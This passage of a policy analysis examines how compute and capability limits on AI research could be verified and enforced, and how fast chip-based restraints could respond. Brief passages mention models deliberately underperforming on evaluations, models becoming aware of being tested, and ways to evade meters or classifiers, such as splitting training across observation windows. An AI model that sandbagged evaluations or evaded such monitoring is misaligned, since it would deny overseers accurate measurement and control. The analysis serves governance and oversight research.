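where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so both fall as predictions improve. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

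Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects new transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI. One milestone might be a successor to current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called on AI labs to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

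In Anthropic's reply of December 4, Kaplan published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three problems with using loss as a limit. First, loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities, and GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Second, developers can change the loss figure by adjusting their training or the format of the test. Third, a limit on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. The third problem matters a lot for limiting automated research, since reinforcement learning is also how models learn to write code.

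Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one company's system cuts the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 130, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this problem. Loss has flaws, but it reflects gains that a limit on computation would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who prefers loss to compute alone because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

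Chip mechanisms could support a test of a model's capabilities, though no chip can measure them by itself. A verifier could measure the model's loss on a secret text inside a sealed facility. For a model with 100 billion weights and a text of a million tokens, this takes about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, or eight minutes on the example chip. Attestation or replay could then show that the company's clusters run the tested model and no other. Meters could show when a new test is due, for instance after every 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of further training.

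The result would still depend on the quality of the test. A model may do much better with other tools or more time, or may deliberately do badly, and Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being evaluated. A developer could also submit a weakened version of its base model unless the verifier could trace the finished model back to it. The United Nations brief lists compliance with safety evaluations among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. That is realistic for checking that a company ran a test, but much less so for proving that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

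The plans therefore ask for different evidence and give the decisions to different people:

| Plan | What it limits | What a verifier must observe | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement by Machine Intelligence Research Institute staff | Size of training runs, and research toward superintelligence | Chips, training runs and researchers' work | A coalition led by the US and China |
| Plan A | Capabilities and the pace of research | Nearly all chips, and the content of research | The US and China jointly, with national regulators |
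| IFP | The riskiest automated research | How companies use chips and staff | The US government, advised by CAISI |
| Pachocki | Perplexity and other measures | Each new model, and progress in monitoring AI | Developers jointly |

### How ready the field is

Barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, by what IFP calls optimistic measures. Most promising methods have no working prototype. Baker and colleagues expect the chip-based and attached layers to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress.

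Plan A's proponents are more hopeful. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years, and Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost several billion dollars, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data center. That schedule seems possible for devices attached to declared buildings, but it would be too short for new security features in the chips themselves. Nobody has yet shown that the attached devices can withstand a hostile state at full scale.

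A shortage of hardware slows testing. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a rack more than $3 million. IFP therefore wants CAISI and industry to form an AI Verification Consortium, which would provide shared testbeds, pay teams to build prototypes and eventually coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data center.

The consortium would also hold contests, with small prizes for solving well-defined problems such as workload classification. In a larger contest, each team would run real AI work on its own cluster of less than a megawatt (up to about 770 H100s) under a mock agreement with the other teams. Teams would win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team had cheated. This would be a much harder test than most experiments so far, in which the same researchers designed both the detector and the disguised workloads. Amodo's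 *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* similarly calls for an independent team of attackers that controls the test plan and publishes failures.

IFP thinks that a government may already be able to enforce a limit domestically through the threat of legal action, before verification technology is ready, but that an international agreement reached today would probably need large-scale inspections or data center shutdowns. Such an agreement would also have to rely heavily on intelligence agencies. Better verification would make milder agreements possible, because governments could limit some uses of a data center without closing it.

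### Intrusion, abuse and openness

Verification can expose a company's secrets. Even in METR's voluntary assessment, Anthropic withheld details that it thought could help competitors, although METR could tell readers when the withholding affected its conclusions. Inspectors from a rival government would be far less welcome. Baker and colleagues propose analyzing sensitive data confidentially and restricting what taps and sensors can send out. Kokotajlo would accept the loss of research secrets because open research helps outsiders notice unsafe practices and hidden loyalties built into a model.

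Critics of Plan A have also called its control of chips Orwellian. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies with the story of a Washington insider who grew tired of hearing technologists say that only a world dictatorship could enforce ordinary regulations. The reply is convincing for rules on a few thousand large data centers. It would weaken if better software let people train dangerous models on much smaller machines, and Astral Codex Ten concedes that completely stopping that trend could require measures that look authoritarian.

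A government might also misuse the system against companies or rivals. Baker and colleagues advise particular caution with mechanisms that can enforce rules as well as verify them, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. IFP wants to avoid creating a regulator that a few companies could capture. Neither safeguard would preserve an agreement if a major power decided to leave. Kokotajlo warns that the race could then resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, so Plan A would have the parties destroy the data centers built since the deal.

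Proponents of a slowdown disagree most sharply about open research. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic wanted to restrict who may learn of discoveries, arguing that publishing them would speed up the search for algorithms that need little hardware. Kokotajlo said he was open to stricter controls if there were political support, but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge risks. Another participant pointed out that secrecy would not stop the two governments supervising the research, because both would know about an efficient algorithm and either could run it on hidden chips without the other finding out.

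## How far limits on compute slow software progress

Even a perfectly enforced limit on research compute would slow AI progress only a little if researchers could manage with fewer experiments. They now run many. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its R&D compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs.

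### Experiments and labor as inputs

Economists approach such questions with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. Here the output is the speed at which software improves. The inputs are compute for experiments, *E*, and research labor, *L*, both equal to 1 before the cut. A common form, with equal weights, is

speed = (½E<sup>ρ</sup> + ½L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

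The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimizing company raises its ratio of compute to labor by σ percent. At σ = 0, neither input can replace the other, and the scarcer one limits the speed of progress. At σ = 1, the formula becomes √(E × L). Above 1, researchers can make up for many of the experiments they lack the compute to run by choosing and designing the rest more carefully.

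Suppose a cap cuts experiment compute to a tenth. The table gives the new speed of progress as a share of the old:

| Elasticity (σ) | Labor unchanged | Freed chips run more agents | Cap covers agents too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.83 | 28% | 35% | 10% |
| 1 | 32% | 44% | 10% |
| 2.5 | 46% | 78% | 10% |

The last two columns assume that AI agents do all the research labor. If a company uses 50,000 chips for experiments and 50,000 for agents, a cap that cuts only experiments to a tenth leaves 5,000 chips for them. The company can move the other 45,000 to its agents, which raises *L* to 1.9. If the cap covers both uses, *E* and *L* both fall to a tenth. The formula has constant returns to scale, so progress falls in the same proportion, to 10%, whatever the elasticity σ. A regulator who caps all internal computing therefore doesn't need to know σ to predict the slowdown.

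Human researchers don't run on chips, so their work reduces the slowdown. If people supplied half the labor and σ were 1, a tenfold cut in both kinds of computing would leave software progress at 23% of its original speed. This figure assumes that people can take over the agents' work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a baseline elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between AI and human work, which suggests that people often couldn't.

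Constant returns are also only an assumption. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that two research teams may do the same work twice. The tools for dividing and coordinating research limit how much labor a project can use at once, so a company with more agents than it can coordinate could lose some of them without slowing down.

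Models often account for duplicated work by raising the formula's result to a power, λ. With λ = 0.5, a tenfold cut in both inputs would slow progress to 32% of its original speed instead of 10%. But Chan and colleagues get an average λ of 1.4 from historical estimates in three areas of AI research. With that λ, the same cut would slow progress to 4% of its original speed.

### Evidence from four companies

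In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to infer σ from what AI companies buy. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering headcount, wages, GPU rental prices and training compute. If each company chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, its compute per employee should rise as labor becomes more expensive relative to compute. On logarithmic scales, the slope of that relationship is σ.

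The first version of the analysis uses research compute as the input and gives an elasticity of 2.58. The second uses the number of near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the largest training runs, and gives −0.10. It estimates that number by dividing research compute by training compute, on the assumption that bigger models require bigger experiments. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that labor can't replace such experiments at all. If experiments were cut tenfold with labor unchanged, progress would fall to about 46% of its previous rate under the first version and about 10% under the second.

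The results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive because models grew so quickly. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute as its price fell, as buyers do when a cheap input can replace an expensive one. But if they spent a growing share on experiments even as those became more expensive, they probably can't do without them.

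Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments implies that research compute was nine times training compute, though the two figures may define training differently. If the true ratio was constant, using the wrong value would not change either estimate of σ, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be badly distorted, especially the second.

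Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that the best test would be for a company to randomly assign its teams different amounts of labor and experiment compute. A cheaper test would vary the amount of AI labor instead. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

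### Why compute may not bind until late

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers a different change, in which AI supplies far more labor while compute stays the same. If σ is below 1, extra labor can raise the speed of progress only up to a ceiling:

highest speed = 2<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup> × today's speed

Critics at Epoch AI have pointed to an elasticity of about 0.7 between labor and capital in US manufacturing. Davidson calculates that this would limit AI research to about six times today's speed, no matter how many AI researchers were added.

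Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide to AI research, because researchers can run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and improve every part of the process. The manufacturing studies also measure the effect of more workers but not of smarter or faster ones, and they typically observe only about a twofold change in the ratio of labor to capital. Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten times today's speed is implausible and puts σ most likely between 0.83 and 1. At σ = 0.83, the ceiling is 32 times today's speed. A thousandfold increase in labor would then speed up progress about 10 times, compared with 32 times at σ = 1, and the gap widens greatly with further increases in labor. Davidson concludes that scarce compute probably wouldn't stop an acceleration early on but could well do so later.

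Even if this argument is right, a cap could slow progress substantially. Within Davidson's own range for σ, a tenfold cut in experiments from today's starting point would leave only 28% to 32% of the speed. At σ = 0.83, the cut would also lower the ceiling from 32 times today's speed to 3.2 times. More AI labor would make the cap more effective, and with a thousand times as much, the same cut would leave 15% of the speed. But if σ were 2.5, the cut would leave 98% with that much labor, and a cap that covered only experiments would be almost useless.

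One reply to Davidson is that near-frontier experiments are the scarce resource, and better algorithms don't provide more of them. Chan and colleagues explain that if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, an efficiency gain helps both equally, so the number of such experiments stays the same. Forethought answers that the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell, but software progress didn't slow. Researchers may also be able to learn enough from small experiments.

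Chan and colleagues judge the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, because researchers can already extrapolate to some extent from very small experiments, but these may reveal little about much larger models. METR (2026) finds the evidence for bottlenecks not overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software gains alone will multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year.

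### Gains that appear only at large scale

The software progress of the past decade happened while compute was growing rapidly, and may have depended on that growth. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from small language models, one at a time and in combination, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

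Much of the missing gain seems to come from changes that help large models more than small ones. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of language model, to transformers, the type that most leading models use. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from 8 times to 29 times as the models improved. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023 gives a gain of 352 times for the switch from LSTMs to early transformers. That switch and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

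Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. A lab limited to small experiments might overlook an idea whose benefits appear only at scale. However, the largest model they trained had 29 million weights, so the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and most data improvements.

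These findings show a weakness in the second version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis. If a cap shrinks experiments and final training runs by the same factor, the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same, so that version predicts no slowdown from a lack of experiments. But if the best ideas improve only large models, a laboratory with smaller models would gain less from each discovery.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the strongest assumption about compute, that it is the only input to algorithmic research. They measure progress by the time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take humans. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. OpenAI's spending projections imply that compute will grow more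 slowly from about 2028. Under that slowdown, the model predicts AI systems that complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029.

A fixed cap would stop compute from growing. Progress in this model would then slow gradually, because new ideas become harder to find. The slowdown would be weaker if labor also contributed to progress and kept growing.

### How better algorithms erode a fixed cap

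A compute cap limits the number of operations, but better algorithms achieve more with each one. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then after two years a cap of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per month would allow research that would have taken 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per month at the start.

Estimates of the yearly gain differ widely. Apart from the estimate that Chan and colleagues use, the rates in this table come from studies that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed:

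| Yearly gain | What it covers | Work a fixed cap allows after two years (start = 1) | Time to offset a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 2.3 | 5.7 years |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 6.3 | 2.5 years |
| 3 times | Pretraining, earlier estimate | 9 | 2.1 years |
| 3.5 times | All training methods | 12 | 1.8 years |
| 6.3 times | Estimate used by Chan and colleagues | 40 | 1.2 years |
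| 10 times | All training methods, newer estimate | 100 | 1 year |

A cap on the compute used to run research agents also becomes less effective as inference becomes more efficient. Tadepalli compares this to population growth among automated researchers. Pooling four estimates gives an efficiency gain of about 2.5 times a year, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 7.5 times.

The table's figures are based on efficiency improving at its old pace, although the cap is meant to slow it. If a tenfold cut in compute reduced progress to 32% of its former speed, a threefold yearly gain would become a gain of about 1.4 times, and offsetting the cut would take 6.6 years instead of 2.1. If progress fell to 10%, it would take 21 years. The more a cap slows progress, the longer it lasts, but only if it covers most of the world's research, since a capped company can still adopt methods that others publish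 or that leak from uncapped rivals.

### Lowering the cap over time

A regulator would have to lower the cap by 8.7% a month to keep up with a threefold yearly gain. The cap would fall to one-ninth of its original level after two years and one twenty-seventh after three.

The meters would have to become more accurate as the allowance shrank. In the earlier example of 100,000 H100s, a small but consistent metering error hid about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> of the cluster's 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a month. If research may use a tenth of the total, or 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and the rest serves customers, the hidden amount is most of the research allowance. Two years later, the allowance has shrunk to 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>, and the same error hides about seven times that amount.

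The regulator also has to know how quickly efficiency is improving, which it can't learn by counting operations. If the cap falls threefold a year while efficiency rises tenfold, the amount of research it permits grows elevenfold in two years. If efficiency rises only 1.5 times a year, that amount falls to a quarter over the same period. A regulator could measure the gain by checking how much compute a company's newest methods need to train a model to a fixed score. But companies would have a reason to hold back their best methods, since every reported gain would reduce their allowance.

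Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large transformers that appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs but nothing relative to a simpler transformer.

Exemptions for small clusters would have to shrink along with the cap. The agreement drafted by Machine Intelligence Research Institute staff would let clusters of up to 16 H100s stay unregistered. After two years of threefold annual gains in software efficiency, 16 H100s could do the work that 144 could do at the start. To exempt no more research than before, states would then have to register any cluster with more computing power than about two H100s.

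## How quickly chip restraints could respond

A limit on research compute does little if most of the progress it was meant to slow happens before it takes effect. Classifiers can recognize undeclared training within seconds, but the chips may keep running for days or months while people check the alarm, decide what to do and carry it out on the hardware.

### From an alarm to a slower chip

Suppose a company starts training a model that it has not declared, and a regulator wants to stop it. The response has six stages:

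| Stage | What has to happen | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Instruments record enough of the new activity | 5 seconds | Weeks, for random chip inspections |
| Detection | Software or an inspector marks it as a possible violation | Seconds | Up to a day or more, for disguised training on a facility meter |
| Confirmation | The regulator rules out an error | About two minutes, with repeated readings | Weeks, with replay or site visits |
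| Decision | Someone with authority orders a restriction | No time, if a rule already settles the matter | Months, or longer if it takes a new law |
| Instruction | The restriction reaches the chips | Up to a day, with daily licenses | Up to 30 days with monthly licenses, months for new firmware, years for new silicon |
| Effect | The chips slow down or stop | Under a tenth of a millisecond | Never, for work that has moved to other chips |

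Shorter observation windows reduce accuracy only slightly. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was 98.15% accurate with five-second windows and 98.21% with 30-second ones. However, an evader who knows the window length can exploit it. In one of their tests, the disguised program placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that training filled less than half of each.

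Forbidden research by agents running on an approved model gives no such quick signal. The regulator might learn of it only weeks later, from replayed records or the company's staff.

Nobody has measured how long a government would take to decide, but recent US cases give some idea. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to IFP, so three days could pass before officials heard of one. The November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect within days but gave data centers already above the limit 90 days to comply. The Chip Security Act had not become law more than a year and a half after its introduction.

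The slowest stage therefore depends on what is already in place. If the chips have licenses and the law already covers the case, most of the delay comes from confirmation, decision-making and waiting for the current license to expire. If the chips have no such mechanism, adding one takes from a month or two for simple firmware to more than two years for new silicon. Faster classifiers would hardly shorten the response in either case.

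### How fast progress could become

A delay of a few weeks matters much more if AI is improving quickly. Chan and colleagues describe two opposing forces in fully automated research. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers or more capable ones, but each further improvement is harder to find.

The balance between these forces depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. If research effort grows steadily, software quality doubles *r* times each time effort doubles. When *r* is below 1, progress gradually fades, and when it is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate. When *r* is above 1, progress accelerates because each round of improvement adds more research effort than the next round needs.

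Chan and colleagues report central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in this range after full automation, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Their equation for the pace is

pace ∝ A<sup>λ − β</sup>, with r = λ ÷ β

where *A* is software quality, λ measures the returns to adding researchers, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find. The averages for the three areas are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the pace by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, the pace is more than ten times what it was at the start. A year's worth of progress at the original pace would then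 take about five weeks.

The result is sensitive to *r*. With β at 1, the same equation gives about 31 months for *r* = 1.2 and nine months for *r* = 1.9. The 90% ranges for *r* in two of the three areas also extend well below 1 (0.73 to 2.1 and 0.38 to 2.7), so the data do not rule out that progress would fade.

The calculation also assumes that AI does all the research and that neither compute nor data holds it back. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow or prevent the acceleration:

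- *Diminishing returns.* Ideas become harder to find, and researchers may duplicate one another's work.
- *Compute and data.* Experiments need chips, whose importance as a bottleneck is disputed. The supply of internet text may also grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace.
- *Tasks that resist automation.* A few jobs that only people can do could hold up everything else.
- *Processes that take time.* Training a leading model can take three months or more, however many researchers are waiting for it.

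Developers may be able to avoid some of the delay from experiments and training runs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that more efficient algorithms could make both progressively shorter. Developers can also keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

The estimates of *r* could be too high or too low. They cover years when compute was growing rapidly, so *r* may be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most of them leave out improvements made after pretraining, so the true value could be higher.

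Full automation of AI research may be years away. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that it will come by 2028, according to IFP, while a simple forecast by METR is that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. If full automation came at the start of 2028, research would reach the tenfold pace in mid-2029 under the central calculation. Firmware and attached devices could be in place by then if work on them began soon. Redesigned chips could start shipping in 2028 at the earliest, and a year later older chips would still supply about 44% of installed computing power at the growth rate in the fleet example.

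### What a delay costs

The progress that takes place during a delay is

progress at today's rate = pace relative to today × length of the delay

If research moves at ten times today's pace, a 30-day delay allows as much progress as 300 days would today. The last two columns of the table convert that progress into gains in training efficiency, using Chan and colleagues' figure of one doubling every 4.5 months at today's pace.

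| Delay | A response that might take this long | Progress at ten times today's pace | Efficiency gain at today's pace | Efficiency gain at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Automatic refusal of daily licenses | 10 days | 1.005 times | 1.05 times |
| 30 days | Immediate refusal of monthly licenses | 300 days | 1.16 times | 4.6 times |
| 90 days | A month of deliberation, then two months for new firmware | 900 days | 1.6 times | 95 times |

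At today's pace of research, even the 90-day response might be acceptable. At ten times that pace, it would come after almost two and a half years' worth of progress at today's pace. To limit that to 30 days' worth, a regulator would have to complete all six stages in three days. Weekly licenses would be too slow, because the last chips would stop only after seven days.

The table holds the pace at ten times today's throughout the delay. In Chan and colleagues' equation, the pace would keep rising and roughly double within 30 days, so a 30-day delay would allow about 420 days of progress instead of 300. The equation has no solution for a 90-day delay because the pace becomes infinite about 58 days after it reaches ten times today's. Chan and colleagues note that this cannot happen in reality, since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

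### Automatic triggers and human decisions

A government can decide faster if it settles in advance what will happen when a measurement crosses a threshold. Chan and colleagues argue that governments have to prepare in advance because rapid AI progress would outpace normal policymaking. Under IFP's proposed guidelines, by contrast, officials would only consider a response once a threshold was crossed, and IFP does not specify how much time they would have to decide.

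Fully automatic rules would be faster, but they would also act on false alarms. For example, a rule could stop any chip that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flagged in three successive 30-second windows. The earlier false-alarm example included 99,000 chips that weren't training. If errors were independent, the rule would wrongly stop one of those chips about 2,700 times a day. Requiring five successive flags would take a minute longer and reduce the wrongful stops to one or two a day.

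Requiring more flags before slowing the chips would not protect a legitimate workload that always looks like training, but an hour of human checking could. Even if AI research moved ten times faster than it does today, that hour would allow only as much progress as ten hours do now. The regulator can also use a low threshold to start an investigation and a much higher one to slow the chips, since the classifier's threshold can be adjusted without retraining.

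Outages create the same dilemma here as they do with licenses. If chips stop when the regulator loses contact, a broken cable could shut down a hospital's AI service, but if they keep running, an operator can cut the cable to avoid the restraint. An attacker could also exploit an automatic trigger by breaking into a company's network and starting a small training job to make the company's chips stop.

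Both approaches could be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except one it favors. An automatic rule leaves officials less discretion in each case, but whoever sets the thresholds can still choose ones that suit a favored company. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and internal use of models, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports this power but doubts that the government can avoid contested judgments, because the science of assessing AI risks is still too weak.

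A numerical trigger leaves less room for dispute. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say they think OpenAI's proposed measure is harder to manipulate than a company's written argument that its model is safe. They think developers could still manipulate it, because it should be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it is.

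A regulator could combine the two approaches. An automatic rule would slow the chips for three days, and the restriction would then lapse unless an official confirmed it. A false alarm would slow the operator's chips for three days at most, and a slow official could not delay the first response. The restriction could also be partial. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* favors adjustable government caps and taxes over a complete pause, because nobody can predict exactly when a slowdown will be most useful.

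### What a pause leaves in place

Stopping the chips does not undo what they have already produced. A better training method may be a few pages of code, and the people who have read it will remember the idea. Copying a model with 100 billion weights over a fast link can take less time than collecting five flags from the classifier, and the copy will run on any suitable chip the regulator doesn't control.

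A late response may therefore have to be much stricter to have the same effect. If a company makes training 4.6 times as efficient during a 30-day delay, and the regulator then shuts down 80% of its chips, the remaining 20% can train 92% as many models of a given ability as the whole cluster could before the delay. Deleting the new code would help only if the regulator could find every copy.

Progress may also catch up once a pause ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to faster progress later only if someone suddenly lifts or evades the limit and developers can then largely get back to where they would have been without it. Developers are more likely to catch up this way if software research continues during the pause. A company barred from training large models for six months can still improve its algorithms on small ones, then use all the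 improvements together in its next large run. Raising the limit in small steps would avoid a sudden jump.

If American companies paused earlier, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

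### Anthropic's training delay and waiting period

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI development needs to slow down, but that stopping it completely is infeasible and undesirable.

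Anthropic used the training delay mainly to improve the alignment of its next model and the security of the model's weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

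The AI Futures Project's model suggests that the pause will delay dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) also asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Meters on its clusters could show whether a large run was under way, but not what the company would have done without the pause.

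The waiting period has a larger modeled effect because it applies again with each new model. If new models arrive every 90 days, a 14-day wait still lets agents use the newest one for 76 of them. If automation shortened the interval to 14 days, the agents would always be one model behind. Amodei recommends that the law start with a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Lifland estimated the effects on two milestones, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate a third:

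| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The two sets of estimates support each other only weakly, since both come from the AI Futures Project's modeling. Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. He assumes that the 60- to 90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which limits the delays because, as Gould and Bostock point out, that model is only slightly behind the new one. They conclude that the waiting period would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risks.

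A waiting period has an advantage over the six-stage response because it requires no alarm or emergency decision. The new model is off limits from the start, and the regulator has the whole period to examine it. If confirming a problem and deciding what to do takes ten days, a 14-day wait is just long enough. However, the agents already at work keep making discoveries during the wait.

Chips could help check that a company observes a required delay before deploying a new model internally. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers file a hash of each new model version with an auditor and use that version only for safety tests until a fixed number of days has passed. The delay might start at 10 days and rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, and a public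 body would then confirm or revoke the decision. Attested software on the research cluster could report the hash of the model its agents are using, and the auditor could check when that hash was filed.

This would turn a voluntary promise into something outsiders could verify. After earlier temporary slowdowns at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. The hash would not determine which models have to wait, though. In annawang's version, the rule covers a family of models once any of them is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A company could try to stay below that threshold with many small improvements, and the auditor would have to test the models to find out when they had crossed it.
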